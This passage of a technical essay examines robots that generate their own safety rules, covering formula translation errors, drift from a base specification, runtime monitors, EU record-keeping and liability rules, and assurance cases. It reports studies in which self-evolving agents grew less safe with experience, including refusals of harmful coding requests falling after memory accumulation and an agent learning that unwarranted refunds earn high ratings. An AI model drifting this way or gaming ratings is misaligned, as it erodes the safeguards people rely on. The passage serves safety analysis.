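The test also needs to detect failures independently of the part being tested. If the software counts close passes using the same camera system that missed the patient under the blanket, it will record that delivery as a success. A floor-mounted sensor or a human observer might record the delivery correctly.

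### What the remedies leave uncaught

The simplest way to prevent translation errors is to restrict what the software can write. *LTLGuard* (2026) limits a language model's output to syntactically valid formulas and gives the model relevant examples. With Mistral-7B, a small model, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 10% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning reached only 38.5%. A well-formed formula can still have the wrong condition on one side of an implication.

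A narrower template can prevent more errors. If the software may fill in only the passing distance, as in the preapproved plan for G1, engineers have already fixed the direction of the implication, the scope and the meaning of "distance". The software could still choose a bad number or use the template for a hazard unrelated to passing people, and the template also depends on the same person detector.

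When the software needs more freedom, it can translate the formula back into plain language for a person to check. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules. The swapped version of G2 would read something like "always, if the gap to every person is at least 1 metre, then the robot is passing a person". A nurse who knows no logic could see that this is nonsense.

The fixed rules are important because a language model might hide a mistake in the formula by writing the sentence that the formula should have expressed. Bayat and colleagues told their paraphrasing models to preserve the exact meaning, yet many paraphrases still needed rewriting. Their interface includes a language model's explanation, but the user approves only the sentence that the fixed rules produce. They haven't yet measured how often users catch a wrong formula this way.

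*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) also turns each formula back into ordinary language and compares it with the author's intent. But a generated rule has no human author whose intent could be checked. The comparison can show that the formula matches the sentence the software wrote, such as "Do not drive on wet floors", but a person still has to judge whether that sentence describes a good rule.

Software could show a nurse one situation that the rule allows and one that it forbids, which can reveal problems that are hard to see in the rule's wording. If G2 measures distance between centres, the allowed example might show the robot passing 45 centimetres from a patient's elbow, and the nurse would probably object.

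English and colleagues' results suggest that checking a formula requires both an example that should satisfy it and one that should break it. Their benchmark provides one sequence of events of each kind for every formula. For the best system, between 71% and 80% of formulas accepted the sequence that should satisfy them, but only 46% to 61% also rejected the one that should break them. Some wrong formulas seem to have passed even both tests. In the warehouse tests, 46% of formulas passed both, although the models had linked no more than 24% of the phrases to the right object or action. Examples also can't reveal a grounding error if they come from the robot's own description of the scene, which leaves out the patient under the blanket.

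An independent verifier helps only if it compares the rule with something other than the rule's own wording. Wan and colleagues describe Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes code to watch for failures while the robot works. The system tests whether the code runs, but not whether it checks for the right thing. They contrast it with Eureka, which writes scoring functions for training robots and ranks them using a separate measure of task success. For G2, a separate measure might be the number of times the robot brakes hard near a person. That number should fall if the rule addresses the hazard, but a clear change may take months to appear, and the robot could also reduce the number by avoiding busy wards.

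Software could also refuse to translate sentences it is likely to get wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds this option to existing translators and sets a statistical limit on the rate of incorrect formulas. It also rejects instructions that look unlike the examples used for calibration. This is better than relying on a model's average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a particular translation is right. But a rule about a newly discovered hazard is more likely than most to be rejected as unfamiliar, so a person may have to write the formulas in the cases where the hospital most needs help. The limit also covers only translation errors, so a rule based on a wrong diagnosis would still pass if it were translated correctly.

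The wet-floor rule could also pass the replay test that accepted G2. If the floor was wet only during the near miss with the visitor, the rule would block at least one action in one of the three failed runs, or 33%, which is above the required 30%. It would block at most ten of the 100 useful actions and none in the successful runs, so it would meet the other two limits.

To expose the mistake, an engineer could recreate the near miss in a simulator and change one detail at a time. The robot will still have to brake hard if the visitor steps back on a dry floor, but not if the visitor stands still on a wet one.

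## How a rule set drifts from its original specification

Specification drift is the growing difference between what the base specification allows and what the current rules, as enforced, allow. A hospital can check every new rule carefully and still find, a year later, that its robot no longer behaves as the assessors expected. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of software that modifies itself, argues that safety needs a check when the software accepts an update and another when it reuses the result. Each record describes only one update, so it takes a sequence of records to show whether individually reasonable changes have added up to drift.

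### Three kinds of drift

Engineers can define drift by comparing sets of behaviours. Let B be the base specification and S(t) the enforced set at time t, and let A(…) be the behaviours that obey a set of rules:

```
loosening  = A(S(t)) \ A(B)     (allowed now, forbidden at release)
tightening = A(B) \ A(S(t))     (forbidden now, allowed at release)
```

A change of meaning is a third kind of drift. The text of a rule stays the same, but the perception or selection model has changed, so the rule now applies in different situations. The hospital robot could show all three:

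| Change | Behaviour affected | At release | Now | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software adds G2 | Passing a porter at 0.4 m/s with a 60 cm gap | allowed | forbidden | tightening |
| The software raises B1's limit from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s | Passing a nurse at 0.55 m/s, 1.5 m away | forbidden | allowed | loosening |
| New camera software stops recognising people in wheelchairs | Passing a patient in a wheelchair at 1.2 m/s, 1.5 m away | forbidden | allowed | change of meaning |

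Comparing the old and new lists of rules will reveal the first two changes. The third is probably the most dangerous, but it leaves the list unchanged. Here it loosens B1, but a change of meaning can also tighten a rule. For example, the robot would slow down beside every coat stand if the new software mistook coat stands for people. Retraining the model that selects rules can have the same kind of effect, as when Constraint Space's network learns to leave out B1.

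Engineers can detect a change of meaning only if they define the base specification in terms of real people and real distances. If "person" means whatever the camera software currently detects, B1 will seem to hold however badly the software performs.

A single total can also hide drift. After all three changes, the robot is more careful around porters and less careful around patients in wheelchairs. A hospital that counted only how often the robot slowed down might conclude that nothing had changed.

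### How small errors build up

Suppose each accepted rule has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that all of n rules are right is `0.99^n`, so the chance of at least one wrong rule among 50 is:

```
1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39
```

The table gives the same chance for other numbers of rules and other error rates.

| Rules accepted | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
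| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A review process that gets 99 rules in 100 right isn't good enough for a robot that writes a rule every week, though it would impress most hospitals. Spot checks don't help much. If one rule in a set of 50 is wrong, an assessor who examines five at random has a 10% chance of picking it.

The errors probably aren't independent, because the same model writes all the rules. If it treats drip stands as ordinary furniture, it may make that mistake in a dozen rules and none of the others. The expected number of wrong rules in 50 is still 0.5, but the errors come in clusters. In the extreme case, where all 50 rules are right or all are wrong, the chance of any error falls to 1%, but any error means that all 50 of the hospital's rules are wrong.

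### Constraint Space over fifty scenes

A robot that learns from its mistakes might improve faster than its errors build up. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this for safety rules when they let Constraint Space learn from 50 scenes in five stages. They measured the share of rules selected and counted the plans that passed, meaning that the Safety Inspector accepted the plan and a person then judged it safe and complete. No robot carried out the plans.

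| Scenes learned from so far | Plans that passed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 20 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 30 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 40 | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Wu and colleagues point out that the pass rate was higher in the last stage than in the first, but the difference could easily be luck. If the eight passes in those two stages had fallen at random among their 20 scenes, the last stage would have had five or more about a third of the time. Across all four stages after learning began, there were 13 passes in 40 scenes, or 32.5%, compared with 30% before.

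Larger stages would help. The team would need about 93 scenes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Every stage also used different scenes, so an easy batch can't be distinguished from an improved system. Running a frozen copy of the system on the same scenes would have separated the two, but the team didn't do this. The constraint set, the selection network and the Inspector also changed together, and the team didn't measure the Inspector separately at each stage.

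The pass rate was lowest in the third and fourth stages, when the network selected the largest shares of the applicable rules. Those scenes may have been harder, or the extra rules may have made the tasks harder to complete. The published figures don't show which, because a plan fails if it is either dangerous or unfinished. The experiment therefore can't show whether the system became more permissive, stricter or better.

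### Agents that became less safe with experience

Studies of software agents give stronger evidence of drift, although those agents mostly accumulate advice and habits, not safety rules. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended and sometimes harmful results. It covers changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, but none of its experiments used a robot.

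In a test of memory, a coding agent worked on a set of programming problems for three rounds and saved a summary of useful strategies. Researchers then asked it to write harmful code. The same underlying model refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A seemingly harmless change of workflow had a similar effect. Software searching for better ways to solve coding problems began generating three answers and combining them through a selection step. That step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

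Shao and colleagues also measured how quickly safety declined. When models trained themselves on their own data for 200 steps, safety fell gradually. A customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved differently. It stayed stable for 60 rounds of simulated conversations and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from this it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. (The team used only ten test questions at a time, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.)

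The hospital robot could learn a similar lesson if a nurse praised it for a fast delivery after it had squeezed past a patient. A monthly safety test might then come weeks too late, so testing after every rule change makes more sense.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to robotics in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They tested seven language models on web tasks and on household tasks in a simulator. The agents first collected experience from harmless tasks only. The team then gave them harmful instructions and measured how many they carried out.

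All seven models became less safe in the simulated household. When the agents drew on a fixed store of experience, the share of harmful instructions that GPT-4o carried out rose from 21.2% to 29.0%. The smallest rise was from 25.3% to 28.6%, and the largest was from 24.5% to 36.4%.

Longer instructions can make a language model less reliable whatever they contain. To rule out length as the cause, the team replaced the experience with extra description of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful household instructions that the agents carried out when they kept adding to their memory during use.

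| Model | No experience | Same length, no experience | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |

The control supports the team's view that the content of the experience caused the damage. Extra description alone moved some results by about three percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The rise for Qwen3-235B is no larger than that, so the shared direction of change across all the models is better evidence than any one figure.

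The team examined individual cases and found that past experience mostly showed the agents how to carry out a task and seldom when to refuse one. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Before that, those agents had seemed safe partly because they couldn't complete the task.

Safety kept declining as the agents gained experience, even in runs of about 800 steps. Memories of completed tasks made the agents less cautious. Adding memories of refusals to harmful requests made them more cautious and reduced the problem, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless web tasks.

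A guard made of fixed code wouldn't weaken in this way because it has no memory. The hospital's risk comes from the models around the guard. If the planner that writes or reviews safety rules also receives a growing record of successful deliveries, it may become more likely to approve a rule that lets deliveries continue. Simple instructions protect against this only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

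### Drift that somebody causes on purpose

Anyone who can change the scenes a robot encounters or alter its logs has some control over the rules it learns from experience. A false entry can keep affecting the robot long after the person responsible has left. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists corrupted memory as a cause of repeated unsafe behaviour.

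Hospital staff who mean no harm but find the robot a nuisance might keep stepping in front of it until it learns to avoid their corridor. If the only other route runs through a busy ward, they have moved the hazard to the people there. Tightening the robot's rules can therefore do harm as well as loosening them, and a hospital that protects only its base rules from tampering will miss such changes.

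Zhao and colleagues tested how well MetaAct's replay test works when the recordings used to judge proposed rules are corrupted. They kept the proposed rules the same, corrupted the recordings, and then checked the accepted rules on clean recordings.

| Evidence used in the replay test | Proposed rules accepted | Accepted rules that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.3% | 8.9% |
| 30% label noise | 41.1% | 11.6% |
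| 30% truncation of the recordings | 54.3% | 7.8% |

Label noise here presumably means marking successful runs as failures and vice versa. Out of 100 proposed rules, the test accepted about six harmful and 59 harmless ones with clean evidence, and about five harmful and 36 harmless ones with noisy labels. The noise mainly made the test reject more good rules, which is less worrying in a safety check than accepting more harmful ones.

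The result is less reassuring about deliberate interference. Random errors affect all kinds of recordings, while someone who wants a particular rule accepted would tamper with the few that determine whether it passes. The experiment was also limited to recordings from a text simulator. It left the proposed rules unchanged, so it doesn't cover false evidence that leads the model to write a bad rule.

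One precaution is to require evidence from several days, places and people before a rule becomes permanent, so that no single person can easily supply all of it. Another is to prevent the robot's planner from editing the logs used to judge the rules.

### Comparing the rules with a frozen baseline

Engineers can look for loosening with a refinement check. They keep a frozen copy of the base specification and, after each change, ask a model checker this question:

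```
Is there a behaviour that obeys every rule in S(t)
and breaks at least one rule in B?
```

If no such behaviour exists, the current rules are a refinement of the base specification. If one exists, the tool returns it as an example. After the change to B1, the example might be a robot passing a nurse at 0.55 metres per second, which an engineer can understand at once. Swapping S(t) and B in the question finds tightening.

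A model checker must be given the logical relations between terms. Without the fact that `speed_at_most_0.5` implies `speed_at_most_0.6`, for example, it treats the two statements as unrelated and would report a problem even when the robot's software had made B1 stricter. If the robot selects different rules in different scenes, the check also has to cover every enforced set that the selection model could produce. Enforcing the base rules B at all times makes this unnecessary, because the current rules then always include them.

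Reviewers need to compare each new version with the original as well as with the version before it. Suppose the hospital lets the software raise B1's speed limit by up to 2% at a time without review. After 20 increases of 2%, the limit is `0.5 × 1.02^20`, or about 0.74 metres per second. No single increase looks worth investigating, but the robot may now pass patients almost 50% faster than the assessors allowed.

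A frozen baseline can become outdated, for example when the hospital approves a higher speed in a corridor that is now closed to patients. The check will then report the same known difference every time, and staff may start to ignore its reports. It is better to let people approve a new baseline and keep the original so they can still measure the total change.

Tightening needs a different kind of limit, because every useful new rule forbids something that B allowed. The hospital could replay the whole rule set on recorded deliveries and cap the share of useful actions that the rules may block. This cap would probably have caught the MetaAct combinations that blocked more than half of all actions.

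The refinement check can't detect a change in a statement's meaning. Both sides of the comparison use `person_within_2m`, so the result is the same whether or not the camera software recognises wheelchair users.

### Running the same scenes after every change

A fixed set of test scenes can reveal changes in what the rules mean. Before release, engineers record the sensor data from, say, 200 scenes and independently measure where the people and exits were. After every change, they run the robot's current software on the same recordings and compare its decisions with those it made at release. They have to repeat the test after installing new camera software or retraining a selection model, even when nobody has touched the rules.

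This method avoids the main weakness of the Constraint Space experiment, because the scenes no longer differ between stages. If the robot used to slow down for the patient in scene 43 and now doesn't, the software must be responsible. (Where a model's output varies by chance, engineers have to run each scene several times.)

The set of scenes has to be large enough to include the situations that matter. If a change affects 1% of situations, 200 randomly chosen scenes have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, while 50 have a 39% chance. Rare but serious cases, such as an evacuation, need scenes of their own.

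Some decisions should change. For example, the robot should no longer pass a porter at 60 centimetres after the software adds G2. A person therefore has to decide which differences are intended. Engineers should also withhold some scenes from the software that writes the rules, because it may otherwise write rules that fit the test scenes but do badly elsewhere.

Recorded scenes can't show everything that happens in daily use. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring a safety-regression rate, which is how often a robot violates its protected constraints over the whole evaluation period. They argue that following a system over time can reveal behaviour that a single snapshot misses. For the hospital robot, the rate could be the number of B1 violations per 1,000 deliveries. The count should come from a separate sensor rather than the robot's own camera software.

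### Limits and rollback

The hospital can slow the build-up of errors by limiting how many generated rules the robot may hold. If each rule has a 1% chance of being wrong, a set of 20 has an 18% chance of containing a bad rule, compared with 39% for a set of 50. The robot then needs a way to decide which rules to drop.

An experiment with MetaAct shows how removing the rules with the worst results can go wrong. Agents in the WebShop simulator kept written lessons, and the software deleted a lesson if it had been used at least three times and the agent had succeeded in fewer than half of those uses. This test was very hard to pass because the agent succeeded in only 22% of tasks overall. The software replaced lessons 76 times in 100 episodes, and the agent's score rose by only 0.08 points. When Zhao and colleagues froze the original lessons instead, the score rose by 3.3 points.

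The software deletes a lesson unless it succeeds at least twice in its first three uses. A useless lesson, with the usual 22% success rate, survives 12% of the time. A lesson that doubles the success rate to 44% survives only 41% of the time. The software therefore deletes most of the good lessons and keeps some of the useless ones, which then appear to have excellent records.

An expiry date is more predictable. Each generated rule could lapse after 90 days unless someone renews it. The robot would lose good rules that nobody renewed, but it would fall back to a base specification that assessors have examined.

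Rollback deals with a bad rule that has already taken effect. The hospital restores an earlier version of the robot's rules and keeps a protected core that no update can alter. Rollback has to restore more than the rules, because in a system like Constraint Space, the selection network and the Inspector have also learned from past corrections. If engineers delete a bad rule but keep the retrained network, the robot may still leave out B1. They need to save the rules, the models and the camera software together as one version.

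Later rules may also depend on the bad one. Suppose the bad rule, G1, sent the robot through a service passage, and the robot then wrote three rules about hazards in that passage. Once G1 is removed, those rules may be useless or conflict with the normal route. It is safer to return to the rule set from before G1 and retest each later rule before restoring it.

### Changing a monitor without losing its history

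Rules also have to change at a suitable moment, because the robot may be in the middle of something a rule covers. Suppose a timed version of the hospital's rule B2 requires the robot to move away within ten seconds if it stops in front of an emergency exit. A monitor, software that watches events and reports violations, starts counting when the robot stops. After eight seconds, an update cuts the limit to six.

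If the update replaces the monitor, the count returns to zero and the robot can stay another six seconds, for a total of 14. A 14-second stay breaks both the old rule and the new one, but neither monitor reports it. A robot that changed its rules every five seconds could block the exit indefinitely.

Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, solve this problem by altering the monitor while it runs. Their monitor is an automaton whose current state represents what has happened so far. They tested it on a set of body sensors for hospital patients, built on small Arduino computers. One rule required the thermometer to reply within two seconds of a request, and the pulse sensor to reply within two seconds after that. The automaton has a state for each stage:

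1. The measuring cycle hasn't started.
2. The cycle has started, and no reply is due.
3. The thermometer's reply is due.
4. The pulse sensor's reply is due.
5. Somebody or something has broken the rule.

Suppose the thermometer has replied, and a doctor then adds a glucose sensor. The software adds a state for the new sensor's reply and leaves the monitor waiting for the pulse sensor. A restarted monitor would return to the first state and ignore the rest of the cycle. If an update removes the state the monitor is in, the software moves the monitor to the state for the next reply in the sequence.

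The update joins the queue of events waiting for the monitor. The monitor checks events ahead of the update against the old rule and events behind it against the new one, so the rule never changes halfway through a check. When a time limit changes, the software also rechecks the current state. In the emergency exit example, the monitor would report a violation as soon as the six-second limit took effect, because the robot had already been there for eight seconds.

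Changing a monitor this way took 1.01 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.11 milliseconds for replacing it. For a hospital robot, keeping the history matters more than the speed, since either delay is tiny compared with the time the robot needs to brake.

With fixed rules, the monitors correctly classified all 180 test sequences. Carwehl and colleagues couldn't run the same test for rules that change partway through, because no reference answers exist for such cases. They also cover only certain kinds of change, such as a new time limit or an extra reply, and they leave the decision to change a rule to a person. A hospital that wanted to use the method could create its own reference answers by inserting a rule change at different points in recorded deliveries and having engineers work out the correct verdicts by hand.

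## What records and safety argument a changing rule set needs

Suppose the hospital robot reverses into a porter at 02:10 on 5 May 2027 and breaks her wrist. Before an investigator arrives at ten that morning, an engineer removes the rule that made the robot reverse. The robot now holds only B1 and B2, and the investigator can't tell from them why it reversed.

### What an investigator would need

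The investigator has to reconstruct the enforced set at 02:10, because a rule that the robot held but didn't apply can't have caused the movement. A useful log of the last few seconds might look like this:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 02:09:57 | Rule set 2 is in use (B1, B2, G1). Cameras detect a nurse 1.4 metres ahead. The software applies B1 and G1. |
| 02:09:58 | The planner proposes waiting. The guard rejects this under G1. |
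| 02:09:58 | The planner proposes reversing at 0.4 metres per second. The guard accepts. The rear sensor detects nobody. |
| 02:10:00 | Something touches the back of the robot. |

The robot obeyed all three rules. Judging by the log, G1 caused the planner to reverse, but the planner might have reversed anyway. To find out, engineers could rerun the recorded scene several times with G1 and several times without it. They would need the same versions of the planner's model, its instructions and the camera software. If the model's supplier has withdrawn that version, the test may be impossible, so the manufacturer should keep a copy or arrange continued access to it.

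This log doesn't show where G1 came from or who allowed it, so the hospital needs a separate record for each rule. The hospital should store the records and the log outside the robot. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

### Legal duties to keep records

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information available at all times. An investigator could use this to find out what is installed at ten o'clock, but not what was installed at 02:10. The machine must also collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration. Adding G1 plausibly counts as a modification, but this requirement has no retention period.

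Two other requirements do have one. They appear below with the equivalent duty in the EU's AI Act:

| Law | What the record covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, all control systems | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | 5 years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems | Data on the safety-related decisions of software that ensures a safety function | 1 year after collection |
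| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events | 6 months |

Neither of the Machinery Regulation's retention periods clearly covers G1. The five-year period concerns software that someone uploads, whereas the robot wrote G1 itself. The one-year period applies only if the software ensures a safety function, so a manufacturer that describes G1 as a courtesy feature could argue that it need not keep the decision data.

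Both sets of data also exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation doesn't give the hospital or the injured porter a right to see them. iTeh Standards lists a draft European standard, prEN 50742, on protecting machinery against corruption. It covers tracing logs and may eventually clarify the technical duties.

Article 12 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because its logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. But since the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, neither article applies directly to machinery, and the equivalent requirements may not apply until August 2028.

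Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes the danger of this gap. In its invented example, a forklift's automatic brake fails to recognise a worker, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act. That claim understates the one-year requirement for self-evolving systems. But a brake whose model is frozen after release might not count as self-evolving, so the worry is reasonable for the forklift.

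### Liability when a product keeps learning

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for people injured by defective products. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) records, so products sold on 9 December fell under neither the old directive nor the new one. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. Member States must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

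If the hospital's robot went on sale in February 2027, the porter could claim against its manufacturer. She would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence isn't available if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software it can supply updates for. A company that can update the robot remotely would therefore struggle to avoid liability for G1, even though G1 didn't exist when it sold the robot. No court has yet applied the new rules, so this conclusion is a reading of the text.

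The manufacturer would probably remain responsible even if a hospital engineer had approved G1. The manufacturer's control extends to modifications by others that it authorises or consents to, and supplying an "accept" button looks like consent. The Directive also doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the porter when someone else's mistake contributed to the accident.

If the porter presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters if G1 exists only as code and thousands of log entries.

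A court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the porter shows that they are likely but finds them excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, and a good record of G1 would help.

The minimum retention periods are too short for this purpose. The manufacturer could delete the decision data from 5 May 2028, but the porter has three years to start a case, counted from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. Data that the manufacturer has lawfully deleted are no longer at its disposal, so the presumption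 for failing to disclose evidence may not apply.

A more sensible policy than keeping everything would be to keep the rule records and software versions for at least ten years, but only the camera images recorded around accidents, near misses and rule changes. Keeping every image for ten years would be expensive and would intrude on patients' privacy.

Manufacturers may fear that replacing G1 with a better rule would amount to admitting a defect. Under the Directive, a product isn't defective solely because a better version or update appears later, which partly addresses this concern.

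### A safety argument with gaps to fill

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw one in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) give the example of a heating system. Its safety claim depends on three smaller ones: that the control function is safe (supported by simulation), that the monitoring function is safe (supported by testing), and that the two are independent (supported by formal proof).

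The notation can also mark a claim as undeveloped, meaning that its supporting argument is still missing. Calinescu and colleagues use such gaps in ENTRUST, their method for software that reconfigures itself. Before release, engineers verify the controller and write a partial assurance case. During use, the software detects a change, verifies the available configurations, selects one and adds the results to the case, all automatically.

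One of their two case studies is an underwater vehicle that measures the ocean. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules over that distance. The vehicle can change its speed and switch sensors on or off. With invented figures for one sensor that is accurate 90% of the time and uses 4 joules per measurement, the calculation might go like this:

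| Situation | Speed (m/s) | Measurements per second | Accurate measurements per 10 m | Energy per 10 m (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a fault | 2.0 | 5 | 22.5 | 100 |
| After a fault, same speed | 2.0 | 3 | 13.5 | 60 |
| After a fault, slower | 1.25 | 3 | 21.6 | 96 |

The fault makes the old configuration fail the first requirement. The slower configuration satisfies both requirements, so the software can select it and add the new result to the assurance case. If the software can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

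The other case study is a foreign exchange trading system that chooses between outside suppliers for each step of a transaction. At least 90% of transactions must succeed, and the total response time must not exceed five seconds. If the software can't find a suitable combination within two seconds of a change, it skips the step that places the order, to avoid trading on old data. Calinescu and colleagues built proof-of-concept software for both systems and report that ENTRUST could generate assurance cases for them.

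The automatic evidence is reliable only if the model behind it is correct. If the underwater sensor is in fact accurate 80% of the time, the slower configuration gives 19.2 accurate measurements instead of the predicted 21.6. The verification would pass, but the vehicle would miss its target.

ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements and the controlled system are correct. This is a serious limitation for a robot that writes its own rules, because G1 is a new requirement. Software could automatically add evidence that G1 is compatible with B1, but the method would assume, without checking, that G1 is a good rule.

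More recent work makes it easier to keep the argument up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a tool that rebuilds the argument whenever a specification or its verification result changes, and illustrates it with a nuclear radiation inspection. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a method that puts written requirements into templates, generates formal statements from them, checks these against models of a robot's software, and links the results to the relevant claims. Its case studies cover several robots. But if someone changed B1's speed limit to 5 metres per second, tools like these could produce an argument that the robot obeys the new limit without showing that the limit is safe.

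*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for physical systems that learn, proposes linking every safety claim to the assumptions under which its evidence is valid. Evidence from use could then strengthen or invalidate the claim. For example, if new camera software stops recognising people in wheelchairs, every claim that relies on person detection would need fresh evidence. The agenda lists the evolution of assurance cases as a subject that still needs research.

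### A full record for G1

Suppose the hospital lets a new restriction take effect at once and expire after seven days unless someone confirms it. The robot nearly hit the visitor on the afternoon of 4 May, and its software wrote G1 that evening. An engineer labelled the near miss and ran the replay test the next morning. The final record, with invented details, would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Claim it supports |
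|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | 4 May, 14:32. The robot passed a visitor with 60 cm to spare. She stepped back and the robot braked hard. | The hazard is real. |
| Evidence | Sensor recordings from delivery 8. An engineer labelled it a near miss on 5 May at 09:05. | The hazard is real. |
| Model and prompt | Planner model 4.2, rule-writing prompt 17, camera software 3.1 | Engineers can investigate how the rule arose. |
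| Rule in words | Keep 1.5 metres from every person, measured between centres. | The rule addresses the hazard. |
| Rule in code | `G(!person_within_1.5m)` | The code matches the words. |
| Checks before use | Valid formula: passed. Compatible with B1 and B2 in an empty corridor: passed. Permitted action always available: not run. Effect on reversing: not run. | The robot can obey all its rules safely. |
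| Replay test | 5 May, 09:20. Blocked 21 of 100 useful actions, above the limit of 15: failed. | The robot can still do its job. |
| Approver | Nobody approved G1. The hospital's head of engineering approved the seven-day policy. | A named person is responsible. |
| Scope | This robot, in all areas and during all tasks | The evidence covers the rule's actual use. |
| Time in force | 4 May, 20:05, to 5 May, 09:45 | Investigators can reconstruct the enforced set. |
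| Expiry | 11 May, 20:05, unless someone confirms the rule | An unconfirmed rule can't stay indefinitely. |
| Rollback point | Rule set 1 (B1 and B2), with its saved models and camera software | Engineers can undo the change. |

The investigator can now see that G1 was in force at 02:10, that the software adopted it without individual approval, and that nobody had tested its effect on reversing. The head of engineering answers for the policy that allowed this. (That is a matter of responsibility within the hospital, and a court might reach a different conclusion about legal liability.)

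Some entries provide little evidence for their claims. The recordings come from one corridor, but G1 applied everywhere. The text of the rule shows what it requires, but doesn't show that 1.5 metres is the right distance.

The record would have been more useful before the accident. When G1 took effect, the claim in an assurance case that the robot could obey all its rules safely still lacked evidence. If the software had kept each rule inactive until every such claim had evidence, G1 would not have been in force overnight.

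### Whether a person must review every rule

Supporters of individual review can point out that G1 passed its automatic checks and then injured someone. An engineer who knew about the poor rear sensor might have asked how the robot would keep its distance. ENTRUST doesn't answer this objection, because its automatic steps rely on requirements that people have already judged correct.

The argument against human review is that people are slow and may approve rules without reading them properly. Calinescu and colleagues note that software adaptation is often too complex or too costly for human operators, and that an underwater vehicle may have no contact with its operator during a mission. People have more opportunity to review lasting rules for a robot in a hospital corridor, but someone still has to be available to do it.

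Suppose software writes 100 lasting rules, 90 good and 10 bad. Each good rule prevents one incident every 100 days, and each bad rule causes one every 50 days. Staff notice and remove each bad rule after 30 days of use. The table shows how many incidents result from delaying good rules and using bad ones, assuming reviewers never reject a good rule.

| Policy | Reviewer catches 80% of bad rules | Reviewer catches 20% of bad rules |
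|---|---|---|
| No review | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Review before use, taking 7 days | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Review before use, taking 1 day | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Use at once, review after 7 days | 2.3 | 5.1 |

For example, if an attentive review takes seven days, the delay causes `90 × 7 × 0.01 = 6.3` incidents, and the two bad rules the reviewer misses cause another `2 × 30 × 0.02 = 1.2`. Slow review is worse than no review here. A one-day review is much better, but most of its benefit disappears if the reviewer approves rules as a matter of routine.

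A hospital can test whether reviewers approve rules without careful review by adding a few deliberately bad rules to the queue, blocked from taking effect. If a reviewer approves most of the bad rules, that reviewer's name on a record is little evidence that the rule is safe. Limiting how many rules the software may propose each week would also give reviewers time to read them.

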